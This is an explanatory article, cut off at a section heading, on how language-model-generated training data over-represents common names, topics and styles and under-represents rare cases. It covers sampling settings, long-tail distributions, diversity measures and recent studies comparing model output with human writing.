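# Mode collapse and under-representation in training data generated by language models

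## How language models write training data, and what the long tail is

Synthetic data are training examples that a model writes, rather than examples collected from people or events. Developers use language models to produce them in bulk, largely because they are cheap. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites one comparison for sentences labelled positive or negative. Human labelling of 3,000 sentences took about 1,000 minutes and cost at least $221, while GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced 3,000 in 46 minutes for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences. One reason for gaps like this is that model-written text tends to repeat common names, subjects, styles and viewpoints and omit many rare ones.

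Suppose a retailer wants to train a classifier to pick complaints out of its incoming mail, but has no labelled examples. An engineer sends a language model the request "Write a customer complaint" 10,000 times, does the same for ordinary enquiries, and trains the classifier on the results. It works well on complaints about late parcels and faulty kettles, but fails on the customer who writes three words in capitals and the one who chats politely for two paragraphs before mentioning that the box was empty. The 10,000 generated complaints contain hardly any messages like these.

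In an experiment close to this one, Lin, Hasibi and Verberne (2024, *Generate then Refine*) asked three models to write things people say to an automated assistant, given only the name of an intent, such as freezing a bank account. They then trained a classifier on the output and tested it on what real users had written. On the CLINC150 benchmark, it scored between 70% and 74%, depending on which model wrote the data. The same kind of classifier scored 95.4% when trained on human data. Missing variety accounts for only part of that difference, since some of the generated sentences didn't match their intent. The style also differed from that of real users. One user wrote "i want my chase account blocked immeditately", while a model wrote a polite question followed by an explanation about going on a trip.

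### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole complaint is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

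P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An unusual complaint often needs several unlikely tokens, so its probability can be tiny even when no single step is far-fetched.

The network's raw output is a score uᵢ for each token i. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. At τ = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Above 1, the probabilities move closer together.

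A second common setting is top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced as nucleus sampling. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

In a made-up example of what the two settings do, a model has written "The parcel arrived" and only four words can follow (a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens).

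| Next word | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | τ = 1 with top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 60% | 78.8% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| damaged | 30% | 19.7% | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| empty | 8% | 1.4% | 16.2% | 0 |
| singed | 2% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 0 |

In 10,000 complaints that begin this way, a singed parcel appears about 200 times at temperature τ = 1 and about 9 times at τ = 0.5. With top-p set to 0.9, it never appears, however many complaints the engineer generates.

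Holtzman and colleagues discarded low-probability tokens because text sampled without a cutoff fell apart. When they sampled this way from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, each low-probability token had a negligible chance of being drawn, but there were so many that the program kept drawing them. A news story about unicorns in the Andes drifted into talk of "Bolivian Cavalleros" and lunch. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the program draws has some chance of occurring in real text. However, the threshold may also discard many tokens that could occur in real text.

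Raising the temperature brings back rare words, but also errors. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that much of the probability taken from the top tokens goes to invalid ones.

All this matters more for the retailer than for someone who wants a single complaint. The engineer uses the same request for all 10,000 answers, so any variety among them must come from these random draws.

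The probabilities depend on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may answer a request for a complaint with a complaint, a list of similar requests, or anything else that tends to follow such a line on the web. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with suitable answers. Preference training then moves the model towards answers rated higher by people or by a reward model that imitates their ratings. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). A typical chat model has had all of this training. Preference training can narrow its output, partly because raters tend to prefer familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as typicality bias.

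### The main ways to make synthetic data

The retailer's engineer used the simplest method, a bare request, which needs only a description of the task and no data. It is also the method most prone to repetition. In the research that Nadăs and colleagues survey, sending the same prompt each time gave the least varied datasets and, on several tasks, the worst classifiers. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) also warns that thousands of samples from one unvarying prompt can be highly repetitive.

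Their alternative is to write from attributes, filling in different details before each request. For a travel-planning assistant, they vary the topic (the destination country, the number of travellers) and how the imagined user writes. One user is formal, another types a few keywords, and another is aggressive or uses slang and emojis. In a persona prompt, the detail is a description of a person, and the generator writes as, or for, that person. The collection Persona Hub holds a billion such descriptions. The details can also come from real records. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) gives a prompt for film reviews with slots for the film's title, a plot outline and the verdict the review should reach.

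A developer with a handful of real examples can use a language model to expand them. In the experiments of *How DDAIR you?* (2026), each prompt contains the name of an intent and two to five real utterances for it, and the generator writes one new utterance per call. The result can stay close to its seed. In an example from *Fill In The Gaps* (2024), the seed is a real tweet asking the game company Ubisoft when it would fix the "jager glitch", and the generator's version is a more polite message to Ubisoft about the same glitch.

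Rewriting relies more on real text, since each output starts from a whole document. In one prompt, *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* instructs the model to act as a journalist and paraphrase a given news article into a new report on the same topic. The mix of subjects then follows that of the source articles, while much of the wording comes from the generator.

These methods differ in where the variety comes from. The generator has to supply all of it when given a bare request, but some comes from outside when the method uses attributes, seeds or documents. A rare case is then more likely to appear if somebody listed it or if it was in the real text.

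### The long tail

The cases most at risk belong to the long tail, the many items of a distribution that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of it. The standard mathematical picture is Zipf's law. Rank the items from most to least common, and the item of rank i has probability

pᵢ = i⁻ˢ / Σⱼ j⁻ˢ

where s is the Zipf exponent. For words in a text s is close to 1, so that, as *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* puts it in numbers, the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first and the third a third as often. A larger s means a lighter tail.

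The tail can make up a large share of all cases. If there are 10,000 kinds of complaint and s = 1, the most common kind makes up about 10% of all complaints and the top 100 kinds make up 53%. The other 9,900 kinds make up the remaining 47%, though none of them exceeds about 0.1%. If a classifier's training data included none of those 9,900 kinds, nearly half the complaints it received would be of kinds it was never trained on. At s = 1.2, the same 9,900 kinds make up only 25% of complaints, so a generator that steepens the curve a little can roughly halve the tail's share without eliminating any kind of complaint. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports a slight steepening of this sort in the word frequencies of leading models, compared with the text they were trained on.

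Zipf's law is a rough guide, however. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, note that researchers have claimed to find it in language, the sizes of firms and religions, and links to web pages. In their own tests of three versions of the law on 31,075 English texts, the best one fitted about 40% of the texts. Among very rare words, frequencies fall faster than the simple law predicts. The categories a business cares about can also be more lopsided than Zipf's law with s = 1 predicts. In the company dataset that Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used, one intent accounts for more than half of the training samples, and four others have fewer than 35 samples each.

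Text can be rare in its entities, its style, the social group it concerns or the task case it presents. Among customer complaints, a rare entity might be a ferry company that serves a single island, and a rare style might be a message of three keywords with no verb. A small social group with its own complaint might be deaf customers who cannot cancel an order because the company only takes phone calls. A rare task case might be a message that thanks the company for a refund and mentions in passing that the money went to a closed account. A dataset can cover one of these properties well and another badly. For example, a list of every ferry company in the country would help a dataset cover rare entities, but it would not produce messages without verbs.

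### Correct items, wrong distribution

Each of the retailer's 10,000 messages may be a good complaint. The fault is in the proportions of different kinds of complaint, which nobody can see by reading one message.

When Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, the vast majority of answers were "Valparaíso, Chile". Each of these answers is correct, but together they are useless as a sample of the world's cities. The paper formally defines validity as the total probability that a model gives to acceptable answers, and diversity as how evenly it spreads that probability among them. A model can have nearly perfect validity with almost no diversity.

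The usual quality checks measure how good individual samples are. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out that developers can often score quality one sample at a time and take the average, whereas diversity is difficult to define for a single sample. Most of the methods they survey generate many samples and then filter out the poor ones, which can raise the average quality without improving the proportions of different kinds of samples.

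A recent working system uses both kinds of check. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier with 51 subcategories, for which GPT-4 wrote 45,888 of the 78,358 training samples. Its developers compared each generated sample with their category scheme and removed duplicates of real documents. They also had GPT-4 write more samples for subcategories that had too few. This addresses the distribution across subcategories but not within them, so a subcategory can have enough samples and still contain only one sort of document.

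*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which deals with customer-service conversations, states that synthetic text generally contains too many probable cases and too few improbable ones. This harms the student model, which is trained on the synthetic data, because it learns from frequencies as well as from individual examples. Lin and colleagues noticed that their generators tended to reuse the words of the intent's name in the sentences they wrote. Although one such sentence is harmless, a classifier trained on a thousand of them learns to look for those words, which real customers often leave out.

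### Mode collapse and model collapse

The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell those pictures from real ones. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that real data often have several peaks, or modes, and that a collapsed generator produces samples from only some of them. The training method encourages this because, against a fixed discriminator, the generator scores best by turning every input into the picture the discriminator rates most likely to be real. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, for instance when a generator makes many pictures of the same dog.

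That explanation of mode collapse does not carry over to language models, because they do not normally learn by competing with a discriminator. The term is still used for them, and it means that a generator concentrates on a few common outputs when many others would be valid. Mode collapse is a property of one generator and can be seen in a single dataset.

Model collapse is the degradation that builds up along a chain of models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the cycle: fit a model to real data, sample from it, fit the next model to those samples, and repeat. Researchers disagree about what has to degrade. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions in use. One of them, the disappearance of some of the real data's modes, is sometimes called mode collapse, which helps explain why people confuse the two terms.

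Mode collapse can occur without model collapse. If a generator has learned only from human writing, and preference training then led it to favor complaints about late parcels, it will give the retailer 10,000 of them on the first day. No model has learned from another model's output at that point, and none will until the engineer trains the classifier. The retailer can change its prompts or mix in real complaints the same afternoon, but whether a chain of models degrades depends on what data goes into each new model, which somebody else usually decides.

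## How missing variety is measured

To find out what the 10,000 generated complaints lack, the retailer's engineer has to summarize them in a few numbers. Most measures describe only how much the texts in a dataset differ from one another. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists three measures of diversity for synthetic text: average similarity between texts, the ratio of different words to total words, and the entropy of short word sequences. The engineer could compute all three without looking at any real complaints, so none of them can show that a particular kind of complaint is missing.

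### Repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a dataset by the total number, so a dataset that never repeats an n-gram scores 1. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a translation score based on the n-grams a sentence shares with reference sentences. As *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains, self-BLEU scores each generated sentence against all the others and takes the average, so a lower value means more variety.

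Both expose stock phrases well, but Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that such measures capture only surface variation. "My parcel arrived late" and "The delivery came after the promised date" make the same complaint but share no two-word sequence, so their distinct-2 score is 1, the maximum. "The ferry to Foula never sailed" and "The ferry to Sark never sailed" concern different islands, yet their score is only 0.7.

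Length also distorts these scores. As a text gets longer, more of its words have already appeared, so the ratio of different words to total words falls even if the writing is no duller. The same happens as a dataset grows, so distinct-n is only comparable between datasets of similar size. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting self-BLEU together with the repetition of long n-grams and the compression ratio, which measures how much a program such as zip can shrink the text.

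### Average similarity

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For n texts with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the mean pairwise similarity is

2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

One measure of variety is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of texts. It can detect that two differently worded complaints are about the same thing. But in a set of 1,000 texts, each text belongs to only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so deleting the only complaint about a ferry barely changes the average.

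Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of variety on sequences of datasets in which they changed one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from each other. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network linking the embedded texts, did best overall.

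### Entropy, effective number and the Vendi score

If the engineer can sort the complaints into kinds, and kind i has share pᵢ, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number is exp(H). Ten equally common kinds have an effective number of 10. If one of the ten takes over most of the dataset, the number falls towards 1. It depends on how finely the engineer sorts, since splitting "late parcel" into "one day late" and "a week late" raises it without changing a word of the data.

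The effective number belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, write in terms of an order q:

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, the measure equals the number of kinds present. As q approaches 1, it approaches the effective number, and as q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common kind. Rare kinds therefore count for more when q is small.

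The Vendi score measures variety without sorting the texts. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it using an n × n table of the similarity of every text to every other. The analyst divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the texts spread over independent directions. The score is exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ) and ranges from 1 to n. A score of v means that the dataset is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples, according to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025).

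Pasarkar and Dieng proved that if texts of one kind are identical and texts of different kinds have zero similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the shares of the kinds. The Vendi score then equals the effective number and has the same weakness. In one of their examples, the score was about 3 for a collection with four classes of coloured shape, one of them very rare. They recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. Scoring a large collection is also slow, because the computing time grows with the cube of n. One remedy is to score a random subset, but if the engineer draws 1,000 of the 10,000 complaints, a complaint that occurs once has a 90% chance of being left out.

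### Comparing with real data

Coverage is the fraction of a reference list that appears at least once in the synthetic dataset. Unlike with the measures above, the engineer can use it to identify which kinds are missing. It doesn't measure proportions, since a kind counts as covered whether it appears once or 5,000 times, and it doesn't account for kinds that aren't on the list.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares proportions. If Pᵢ is the share of kind i in real mail and Qᵢ its share in the synthetic data, then

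KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This measure is 0 when the generated and real shares match and infinite if the generator omits even one real kind. Analysts often avoid the infinity by adding a small count to every kind, but the result then depends on that count.

Suppose two common kinds each make up 45% of real mail and 100 rare kinds make up 0.1% each. A generator that writes every rare kind at a tenth of its real rate has a KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), of 0.14, where P is the real distribution and Q is the generator's. A generator that gets every rare kind right but writes the two common ones at 69% and 21% has a divergence of 0.15. The scores are nearly the same, although the faults are very different. KL(P‖Q) is also infinite if the generator omits any kind entirely. Reversing the formula to KL(Q‖P) avoids this, but a generator that omits all 100 rare kinds then scores only 0.11.

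A rank-frequency plot keeps more detail. The engineer ranks the kinds from most to least common and plots frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. Data that follow Zipf's law form a straight line of slope −s. If a filter has removed everything beyond some rank, the curve stops at that rank. If rare kinds survive but have become rarer, the curve falls more steeply than the curve for real data. The plot does not show which kind holds which rank, so a generator that swapped the frequencies of late parcels and singed ones would produce the same curve.

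### Two datasets with the same averages

Two made-up datasets contain 1,000 complaints each, and a reference list contains 500 kinds of complaint found in real mail. In dataset A, one kind appears 480 times and eight others appear 65 times each. In dataset B, three kinds appear 300 times each and another 100 appear once each. In this example, two complaints have a similarity of 0.9 if they are of the same kind and 0.7 otherwise.

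| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Effective number of kinds | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Hill number of order 0.1 | 8.7 | 82 |
| Kinds present | 9 | 103 |
| Coverage of the 500 kinds | 1.8% | 20.6% |

The datasets are equally varied by the measures in the first two rows, yet B contains more than eleven times as many kinds. The averages don't show this difference because they weight each kind by how common it is. B's 100 rare kinds together contribute 0.69 of its entropy of 1.77. A lacks these kinds but reaches a similar entropy by spreading half its complaints over eight medium-sized kinds. An average fixes only one combination of the shares, so two datasets can have the same average but very different individual shares.

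Dataset B may not be good training data, because three kinds make up 90% of it and a student model may not learn anything from a single example of a rare kind.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known recent evidence of mode collapse relies on average similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as "Write a May the 4th joke". They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, then compared embeddings of the answers.

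A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Rewording the request made little difference, with an average similarity of 0.82 among answers to one wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings. When Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models and selected the 50 most similar for each request, those 50 came from about eight models on average. If this is right, a developer who combines several generators may gain less variety than expected.

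In one study, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The study reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged both the example and the measure in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rarer images. Of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used something related to weaving. The critics therefore describe one dominant image with a long tail of rarer ones, rather than two clusters.

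The effective number of vehicles among the 750 answers was 6.23, but 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and each metaphor was counted separately. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number was 1.86. In the answers from Jiang's team, the number fell from 7.11 to 2.05 when the critics left out one model that had replied with long brainstorming lists. Anyone evaluating verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, must also choose what to count.

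Time was also a favorable example, because a single model's metaphors were more alike for time than for any of the other 11 topics Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen in advance.

The more general objection concerns what counts as similar. Jiang's team had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, whose median similarity is about 0.11. By that standard, 0.8 looks extreme. But two answers to one request share a topic, a language and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. To estimate how much similarity this alone produces, the critics took answers from Jiang's team and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways:

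- A language model labelled the idea in each answer, for 15 requests. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8.
- A clustering program grouped the embeddings, for 50 requests. The median similarity of pairs from different clusters was 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

A cosine similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair does not, the first pair has the higher similarity only about 73% of the time.

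The critics do not dispute that the metaphors are heavily concentrated on rivers, and their own models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. Some excess similarity also remains under their stricter comparison. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The critics conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they leave open whether one exists.

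Neither team had measured how varied people's answers are. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so models that favor this metaphor might be imitating people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

### People answering the same prompts

A month later, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which volunteers had written at least three answers to most prompts. They then had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

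The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since nobody can ask one person the same question 50 times afresh. In this comparison, the models were more alike than the people by 0.093, and they were more alike in every language except Basque. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.8 and 0.11, but for these models at least, it provides the main evidence missing from Jiang and colleagues' argument.

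The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have made them look more alike. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from the same model by counting shared four-character sequences, a method that needs no embeddings. The overlap was 0.275 between answers from the same model and 0.133 between answers from different people, and the gap hardly changed when they cut every answer to 500 characters. This is only a rough correction, because it compares complete human answers with the openings of longer model answers. The study also included only about three human answers per prompt and no proprietary models.

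Some of the smallest models appeared unusually diverse, in a few cases more diverse than people, but their answers in languages other than English had broken down into incoherent strings of characters. High diversity is therefore desirable only if the texts are also valid.

### What a sound measurement needs

An average measure of variety does not show what is missing, even with a good human baseline. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history, and collected over 70,000 events. Two lists from ChatGPT had on average only 18 events in 100 in common, which suggests plenty of variety, but some events were still missing or rare. The fall of Rome in 476 appeared hundreds of times, while the fall of Angkor in 1431 and the destruction of Benin City in 1897 never appeared, and contraception came up three times.

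Kayser-Bril noticed these gaps after reading the lists, and a determined reader can find gaps in any dataset. A fairer test is to list the rare items before generating any data. The retailer's engineer could ask the staff who answer the mail for 50 rare kinds of complaint, then count how many appear in the synthetic data.

That count also needs a baseline, because a sample of real data can miss rare items too. If each of the 50 kinds makes up 0.1% of real mail, a random sample of 1,000 real complaints will contain about 32 of the 50 kinds. A synthetic dataset of the same size that contains 30 is close to that baseline, while one that contains five is far below it. Larger datasets allow firmer conclusions about a single kind. If complaints about closed bank accounts never appear in 10,000 independent answers to the same prompt, the engineer can be 95% confident that the generator writes them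 less than about 0.03% of the time.

The real complaints should fit the request used to generate the synthetic ones, so the engineer should set aside ordinary enquiries before comparing the two sets. Both sets should contain the same number of complaints, with lengths matched as far as possible. The engineer should also read the real complaints, because some will be of kinds that the staff forgot to put on the list.

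## Which names, subjects, styles and extreme values go missing

Few researchers have listed rare items in advance and counted how many a generator produces. Most start from whatever a model overuses and compare its frequency with that in human text. Overuse of one item leaves less room for others: if too many stories are set in lighthouses, too few are set elsewhere. But this comparison doesn't show whether the other items are absent or only too rare. Some studies measure only average variety, which can't distinguish the two either.

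### Names and places in stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, OLMo 7b Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model received five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. These words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions and one place, the lighthouse, which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

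The 88.3% figure is hard to judge alone because the 11 words were the most common names, places and professions in the generated stories. The 11 most common in human stories would also cover a fair share of those stories. A better test is how often the same words occur in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno counted them in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and in the web fiction used in OLMo 3's pre-training, its initial training to predict text.

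| Occurrences per million words | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 |

Choosing words because they are common in the generated stories inflates these gaps, but it is very unlikely to fully explain why the name Elias is 900 times as common in those stories as in the novels. A difference between amateur fiction and novels doesn't explain the gaps either, since the words appeared at similar rates in the novels and in stories from a Reddit writing forum. The words are more common in the data used for preference training, but still much rarer than in the generated stories.

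Other names and places still appeared. Even after the researchers dropped words that fewer than half of the models produced, 247 places, 71 names and 345 professions remained. The study therefore shows that many items are too rare, but it doesn't identify any that are absent.

*Antislop* (2025) reports that Google's gemma-3-12b used the name Elara 85,513 times as often as human writers did. Human writers hardly use the name, so almost any use by a model produces a huge ratio. The paper also reports that sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in model text as in human text. That ratio is far smaller, but people write such sentences more often than they use the name Elara, so the excess could affect many more texts.

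Asking for a name alone produces even less variety. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 times for the name of a software developer in a novel, and received "Marcus Chen" every time. For a woman living in York, 100 requests produced 15 different full names, all with the first name Eleanor. Of the 100 men living in York, 99 were called Thomas and one William. Counting only full names would miss that no other first name appeared among the women. But 100 identical first names show only, with 95% confidence, that all other first names together have a probability below about 3%.

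### Combinations of names

A dataset can contain every item on two lists and still lack most combinations of them. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 complaints cover ten kinds of problem and ten tones of voice. If each kind of problem always appears with its own tone, so that complaints about late parcels are always sarcastic and complaints about faulty kettles are always apologetic, the dataset includes every problem and every tone but only 10 of the 100 possible combinations.

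Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, studied the names that language models give to invented experts. They gave nine versions of Claude a set of 30 prompts, each asking for two characters, such as the co-authors of a paper or the founders of a laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 60% of its responses, Marcus Chen in 30%, and both in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its responses to such prompts. GPT models often used the name Elara Voss but did not regularly pair it with any other name.

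The paper describes the pairings as far above chance, which is true if chance means drawing two names at random from all the names people have. But two names that a model overuses will often appear together even if it chooses each one independently. If Claude Sonnet 4 had chosen Elena and Marcus independently at the rates above, they would have appeared together in about 5 of the 30 responses, compared with the 7 observed. Across all nine versions, they appeared together in 26 responses, about twice the 13 or so expected from independent choices. This suggests that the names' separate frequencies don't fully explain the pairing. Some of the excess may come from the prompts, since a request for two scientists in a thriller may favor both names.

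The pair became rarer in later versions and never appeared in the responses of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this as deliberate suppression by the developer, although the counts alone can't establish the cause. The decline of one name also doesn't prove that variety has increased, since Elena Vasquez had itself replaced Elena Rodriguez, which had been common earlier.

In earlier work, Brzozowski found the name Elena Rodriguez while examining models trained on synthetic data. Claude Sonnet had written the data for five unrelated subjects and used the name in all five. Someone reading the data for only one subject would not have noticed the repetition. Such names also reach public archives, where later developers may collect them as real text. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers attributed to two nonexistent journals.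 They had searched by journal title, not by author, and the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

### Opinions and ways of solving a problem

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) use the term "generative monoculture" when some property of a model's output, such as the opinions it expresses, varies less than in human text that the model probably learned from. They tested for this using 742 books, with ten Goodreads reviews of each. They had several models write up to ten reviews per book, then used a classifier to label every review positive or negative.

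The classifier found only positive reviews for 2.8% of the books when people wrote them. The figure was 5.9% for Llama-2, a base model from Meta, 82.1% for the chat version of the same model, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write as a particular person, 97.6% of the books still received only positive reviews.

The sampled reviews from the OpenAI models therefore contained no negative opinions. A developer who used them to train a sentiment classifier would have no examples of one of its two categories, but would notice that quickly and ask for negative reviews. Missing subjects are harder to notice. Reviews from Llama-2's chat version covered fewer topics per book than human reviews did, and a group of topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" was much rarer.

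For each of 100 easy problems from a programming competition, the researchers compared 20 correct human solutions with correct solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A program that detects copied code gave the human solutions a similarity score of zero on every problem, while the models' solutions scored very high. The models also used a narrower range of algorithms, according to labels assigned by GPT-3.5. These results show that the models' solutions had low diversity on average, but they don't identify any algorithm that the models never use.

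Less variety in code is sometimes acceptable. The models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as human ones, and they generally ran faster and used less memory. A developer who wants to train a model to write good code has little reason to restore the slow solutions. But a tool that marks students' homework has to recognize the unusual methods that students use.

In both tests, the researchers compared repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. This comparison applies to the retailer, whose engineer uses one generator in place of thousands of customers.

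### Vocabulary and grammar

Researchers can search for missing items more systematically in grammar because linguists have already compiled long lists of constructions. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) used a computer grammar of English with about 44,000 word entries, one for each grammatical use of a word. It compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with paragraphs that six models from 2023 wrote when given the same headlines and first three words.

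In equal-sized samples, the journalists used between 5,302 and 6,212 entries that a given model did not, while each model used only 2,015 to 2,745 entries that the journalists did not. Any sample misses some rare words, but the difference suggests that each model has a narrower vocabulary than the journalists.

The result reversed when the researchers pooled the six models' output and took a sample of the same size. This sample lacked 1,721 of the journalists' entries but contained 2,398 that the journalists had not used. Combining generators can therefore add variety, at least in vocabulary and for these older models. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that newer models give similar answers, because that finding concerns meaning.

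The grammar also sorts words into about 1,400 types according to how they behave in a sentence. The pooled models never used 66 types that the journalists did. Almost all of these were rare, but one of the few common ones was "if" in phrases such as "the happy if confused customer". The journalists' sample also lacked 70 types that the models used, so on this evidence the models' range of word types was different from the journalists' but no smaller.

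Counting types doesn't show how often a writer uses unusual sentences. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) compared human text with model-written versions in the same domains on several measures of sentence complexity. The models' sentences varied less, and fewer of them had unusual values. The average often shifted too, but it can mislead on its own, because a generator may match the average complexity of human sentences while writing few that are very simple or very complex.

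Stock phrases are easier for readers to spot. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes model-written counterparts to standard collections of English and Czech text. In the English one, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words, and models from several companies use it. Repeated four-word phrases are also much more common in the Czech collection than in its human original, but the largest peaks come from Gemini models. One very repetitive model can make a whole collection look more repetitive than the text from most of the models in it.

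### Datasets built for training

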